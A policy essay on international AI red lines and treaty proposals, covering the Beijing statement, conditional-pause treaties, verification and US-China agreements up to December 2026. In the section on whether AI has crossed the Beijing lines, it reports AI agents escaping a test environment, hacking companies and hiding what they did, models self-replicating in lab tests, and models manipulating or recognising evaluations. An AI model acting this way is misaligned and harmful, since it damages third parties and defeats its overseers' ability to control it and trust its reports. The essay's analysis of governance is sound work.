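If Congress forced American companies to halt AI development at some threshold, Chinese developers could carry on past it, and vice versa, so each government has a reason not to go first. International red lines would weaken that reason by holding the main AI powers to the same limits. Scientists and campaigners have proposed several such limits, but by early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to any that would require either to stop an AI project.

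### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024, IDAIS, a series of meetings that brings together leading AI scientists from China and the West, produced a statement in Beijing with five red lines:

- Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build another system as capable, without explicit human approval and help.
- Power seeking: no system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence.
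- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

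The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a model could cross them in a laboratory without harming anyone, while the line on power seeking forbids only actions.

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules for AI developers met a common standard.

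Two nonprofits launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It has far more supporters but endorses no specific red lines, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They asked governments for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

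It gives examples of forbidden uses, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, and of forbidden behaviors, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. A government can obey a ban on a use by controlling what its own officials do, but a ban on a behavior also requires developers to know how their models will act.

Leaving the red lines open made the call easier to sign but left most of the negotiating undone. The organizers' plan for the end of 2026 was more modest than the call. They would have accepted a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them.

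### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and drafted one of their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under it, any model that takes more than a set amount of computing power to train would have to undergo audits during its development. Government AI safety institutes would carry out the most sensitive audits. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country where it was being developed would have to make sure that work on it paused.

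Crossing the compute threshold therefore leads to an audit, and only a bad audit leads to a pause. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and would work only if both the United States and China joined. The institutes would decide what risk is unacceptable. This would let them respond to dangers that nobody had listed, but two institutes could disagree about the same model.

The negotiators would first have to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, compared with 10^26 in California's law. The choice determines how easily a country could hide a violation. The table assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training.

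| Training compute | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1 (it would finish in 29 days) |
| 10^23 | 29 |
| 10^24 | 290 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 |

A site with 29,000 chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide, while 29 chips fit in a cabinet or two. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but other countries would have little chance of catching a violation.

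This problem gets worse as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 2,900 chips today will need about 110 in three years. A threshold low enough to cover that run would apply to projects that nobody could detect from outside.

Once a threshold is set, someone has to report who is approaching it. Chip makers could report their sales, and cloud companies could check who their customers are and report how much computing those customers use. A government that wanted to cheat could tell its own companies to leave things out of their reports, so other countries would need independent evidence. Scholefield and colleagues rank four sources of this evidence from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, satellites and other remote sensing, inspections, and devices built into the chips.

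The easier methods of verifying compliance reveal less. A satellite can show that a data center exists and is giving off heat, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector might be able to tell, and a device on the chip might monitor this continuously. But the devices need more research, and countries would have to replace or modify many of the chips already in use. Inspections also require a country willing to demand them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand a challenge inspection of a suspected violator since 1997, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

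The next step is to rule on whether a model is too dangerous. Because the audits may require access to secrets, each institute would probably examine the models developed in its own country, and the others would have to accept its findings. This is a weakness because an institute may find it hard to rule against its own country's best company. EU finance ministers have been unwilling to rule even against other members' budgets.

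If a government refused to pause a dangerous project, the others could impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a more forceful design, in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI chips and can shut the chips down by withholding a key. Nobody has built such a system, and Finke expects that without one the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

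The members would also need a release condition, which states when the limit can be relaxed or ended. Finke looked at past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that stated when its goal would be achieved and the treaty would end. For AI, Finke recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period, during which a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up, since the fastest a frontier data center has been built so far is about four months.

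### What happens when one state doubts another

Suppose two countries have agreed to pause, and one of them thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other has a secret project. Its satellites and customs analysts would find such a project 70 percent of the time. If they find nothing, its estimate falls to about 11 percent. A second method that was just as good, and failed for unrelated reasons, would bring the estimate below 4 percent. But a government that hides a project from satellites will probably hide it from customs analysts as well, so the second method would lower the estimate by less.

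Whether 11 percent is low enough depends on what the doubting country thinks it could lose. A government that mostly fears an accident might accept it, but one that expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone else permanently might not accept even 4 percent.

Monitoring also has to be fast. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States paused and China secretly continued at its usual pace, China would catch up in about seven months, so detecting the secret work after a year would be too late.

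An accusation could be as damaging as a violation. If one country says that a data center is training a forbidden model, the other can reply that the center is running ordinary services. Inspectors could settle the question, but they might also see commercial secrets or military work. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, have military or intelligence value. A government with legitimate secrets therefore has as much reason to turn inspectors away as one that is cheating, and its rival can't tell which it is. Inspectors from an international body would reduce suspicion, though both countries would still have to let them in.

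### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman thinks the United States and China can make an agreement even though they don't trust each other and won't soon agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI. Wagman argues that neither country would benefit from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone start a pandemic, so they should negotiate the conditions for slowing down rather than the overall pace of development. Both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development once agreed warning signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it.

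The plan is a conditional commitment between states that would be triggered well before the danger arises. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, but the plan still requires each country to be able to see the warning signs in the other.

| Warning sign Wagman suggests | Whether a rival could see it |
|---|---|
| AI doing much more AI research on its own | Hardly, without access to the developer |
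| Models trying to manipulate their tests | Only if the developer reports it |
| Rapid progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Partly, by testing models after their release |
| Unusual growth in computing power | Largely, from chip sales, power use and satellites |
| Practices that make AI systems harder for people to monitor | Hardly, without access to the developer |

Computing power is the warning sign that rival countries can observe most easily, but it is only loosely related to danger. The growth of automated research is probably the most informative sign, but METR's evaluators could estimate its effect only roughly even from inside Anthropic, and Chinese officials would have to judge it from outside. Wagman recognizes that placing evaluators inside companies doesn't solve the problem of verification between countries, because Beijing has little reason to believe an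 American evaluator.

Cheating also has to carry a heavy penalty. The most obvious one the US could impose is cutting off advanced chips, but a threat works only if the pressure eases when the other side complies. The Trump administration tightened China's access to chips in the same week that Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026. The threat also weakens as China's own chips improve. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it could still buy.

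The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman chaired, offers a useful comparison. It fights money laundering without a treaty. Its members review one another's controls and publish a list of countries with serious weaknesses, which banks then treat with more suspicion. This penalizes bad behavior without requiring trust, but it works best against countries that depend on foreign banks. In 2016 the reviewers found serious gaps in American rules for identifying who owns companies, yet the task force never put the United States on its list. An AI pact would have to restrain the United States and China above all.

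Wagman is right that rivals can make agreements without trusting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear missiles. But those agreements relied on counting large objects that satellites could photograph. An AI pact on the same principle could start with limits on computing power and add other warning signs once both countries could check them.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution propose a more modest goal. According to PYMNTS, they want the two countries to exchange technical information about reducing risk rather than treat the talks as arms control. This exchange wouldn't restrain anyone, but it may have to come first, because the two governments can't agree on a warning sign until they know how each measures it.

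### Whether AI has crossed the Beijing lines

| Beijing line | Closest event | Has AI crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Models copied themselves in laboratory tests, and AI does a growing share of AI research | Arguably for copying, but people still direct the research |
| Power seeking | OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and got into other companies' systems | Depends on what "unduly" means |
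| Weapons | Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards | Probably, for models without safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | The same OpenAI agents hacked at least two companies | Probably, since the line forbids the ability |
| Deception | Models increasingly recognize tests, and the agents tried to hide what they were doing | No public evidence that any model does this consistently |

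In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made the most direct claim that AI had crossed a red line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that two models with public weights had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. But the researchers had given the models the task and the tools, so the models had human approval and some human help. Copying files on an undefended computer is also much easier than surviving on the internet while people try to shut the model down.

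The case is stronger for cyberattacks. The Beijing line forbids systems that are able to cause "serious financial losses" on their own, even if they haven't yet done so. The known damage from OpenAI's agents was small, so they may not have caused such losses. But in August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model could attack well-defended systems without being told how, and a model that can do that can almost certainly cause serious financial losses.

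A model crosses the red line on deception if it consistently misleads its developers and regulators about what it can do, but they can catch it only if it deceives them poorly.

No government has adopted the Beijing lines, so nobody has the authority to decide whether a model has crossed one, and no response is required if it has. Governments did react to the incidents of 2026. A US task force told companies to report and fix rogue behavior, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume its training.

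### What governments have agreed

The organizers of the Global Call had hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, would define a set of red lines. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group in the consultations beforehand whose first priority was capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A government with no frontier developers has little to restrain and may care more about being left behind. This supports the view of Scholefield and colleagues that sharing AI's benefits, along with trade, is one of the most promising ways to get countries to sign a treaty.

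On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. That one-year period would end almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

The United States opposes global control of AI. During the General Assembly's opening week in September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the country rejected any attempt by international bodies to centralize control. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump again opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

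His administration has been more willing to deal with China directly. In May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a result of a summit in Beijing, though the US did not issue a matching statement at first, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) noted. The two countries held the first session in September within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

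Trump and Xi's summit in Washington later that month produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it did produce a plan for a hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Neither quoted passage defines an incident, requires a government to report one, or specifies how the other government should respond to a report.

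A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese banks, a quick call might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an act of war. The hotline would work better with a deadline for reporting incidents, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests about 72 hours. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would help with the measurement problem in Wagman's plan.

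The two countries have come closest to an actual red line on weapons. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a person had made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. But each government wants to control its own forces whatever its rival does, so it gives up little by making the promise. Pausing a valuable AI project is a much greater sacrifice, and this agreement is weak evidence that they would accept it.

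Other governments have tried to make progress without the two leading powers. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

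| Initiative | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | None | None |
| Guterres's one-year deadline | None yet | None yet |
| US-China hotline | An AI incident, not defined in the announcements | None stated |
| US-China statements on weapons | None, because they apply at once | None stated if a country breaks its word |
| Paris Call | A serious incident | Share an alert |
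| Manchester Compact | Not yet negotiated | Not yet negotiated |

Only the Paris Call links a signal to a promised action, which is to tell other people. None of these initiatives requires anyone to slow or stop AI development when a signal appears.

### Whether states can agree before a crisis

Critics say red lines are too vague to enforce. For example, an AI agent that rents extra computing power to finish a job has increased its power, but few people would want to ban that. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly forbidden, then using specific cases to narrow the gray area between them. According to the post, this is harder for power seeking than for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions.

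Treaties can also work with broad definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals for any purpose it doesn't permit, and lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. An AI treaty could combine a broad ban with a list of tests. That list would need to change much faster than the chemical lists do, and rival governments would have to agree on each change.

Verification is a harder problem, partly because countries can hide projects. The same OECD post also acknowledges that developers of current language models probably can't prove that their models will stay within the lines. It argues that regulators should set the standard anyway, just as they require a nuclear plant to be extremely safe whether or not its operator knows how to build one. This position is consistent if the danger is great enough, but governments that accepted it would be banning many current models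 until someone found a better way to build them. It would therefore not appeal to people who support conditional commitments so that AI development can continue until there is evidence of danger.

The last objection is that governments will act only after a disaster. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to concrete harm, and recommend a system for reporting incidents so that governments act on smaller harms before a catastrophe occurs. The events of 2026 give some support to the idea that smaller harms can prompt action. The US-China hotline and the Paris Call both followed within four months of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked other companies, though both agreements were minor, as was the incident.

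Governments can also write much of an agreement before they are ready to accept its limits. In March 1985 they adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer that required no binding cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Two months later, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and by September 1987 countries had used the framework to agree on cuts in the Montreal Protocol. A draft AI treaty, with inspectors already trained and tests already chosen, could likewise save time after a serious warning. The comparison is imperfect because chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, while a country that paused its most advanced AI would have nothing equivalent to sell. A dangerous AI system might also leave governments much less than two years to finish negotiating.
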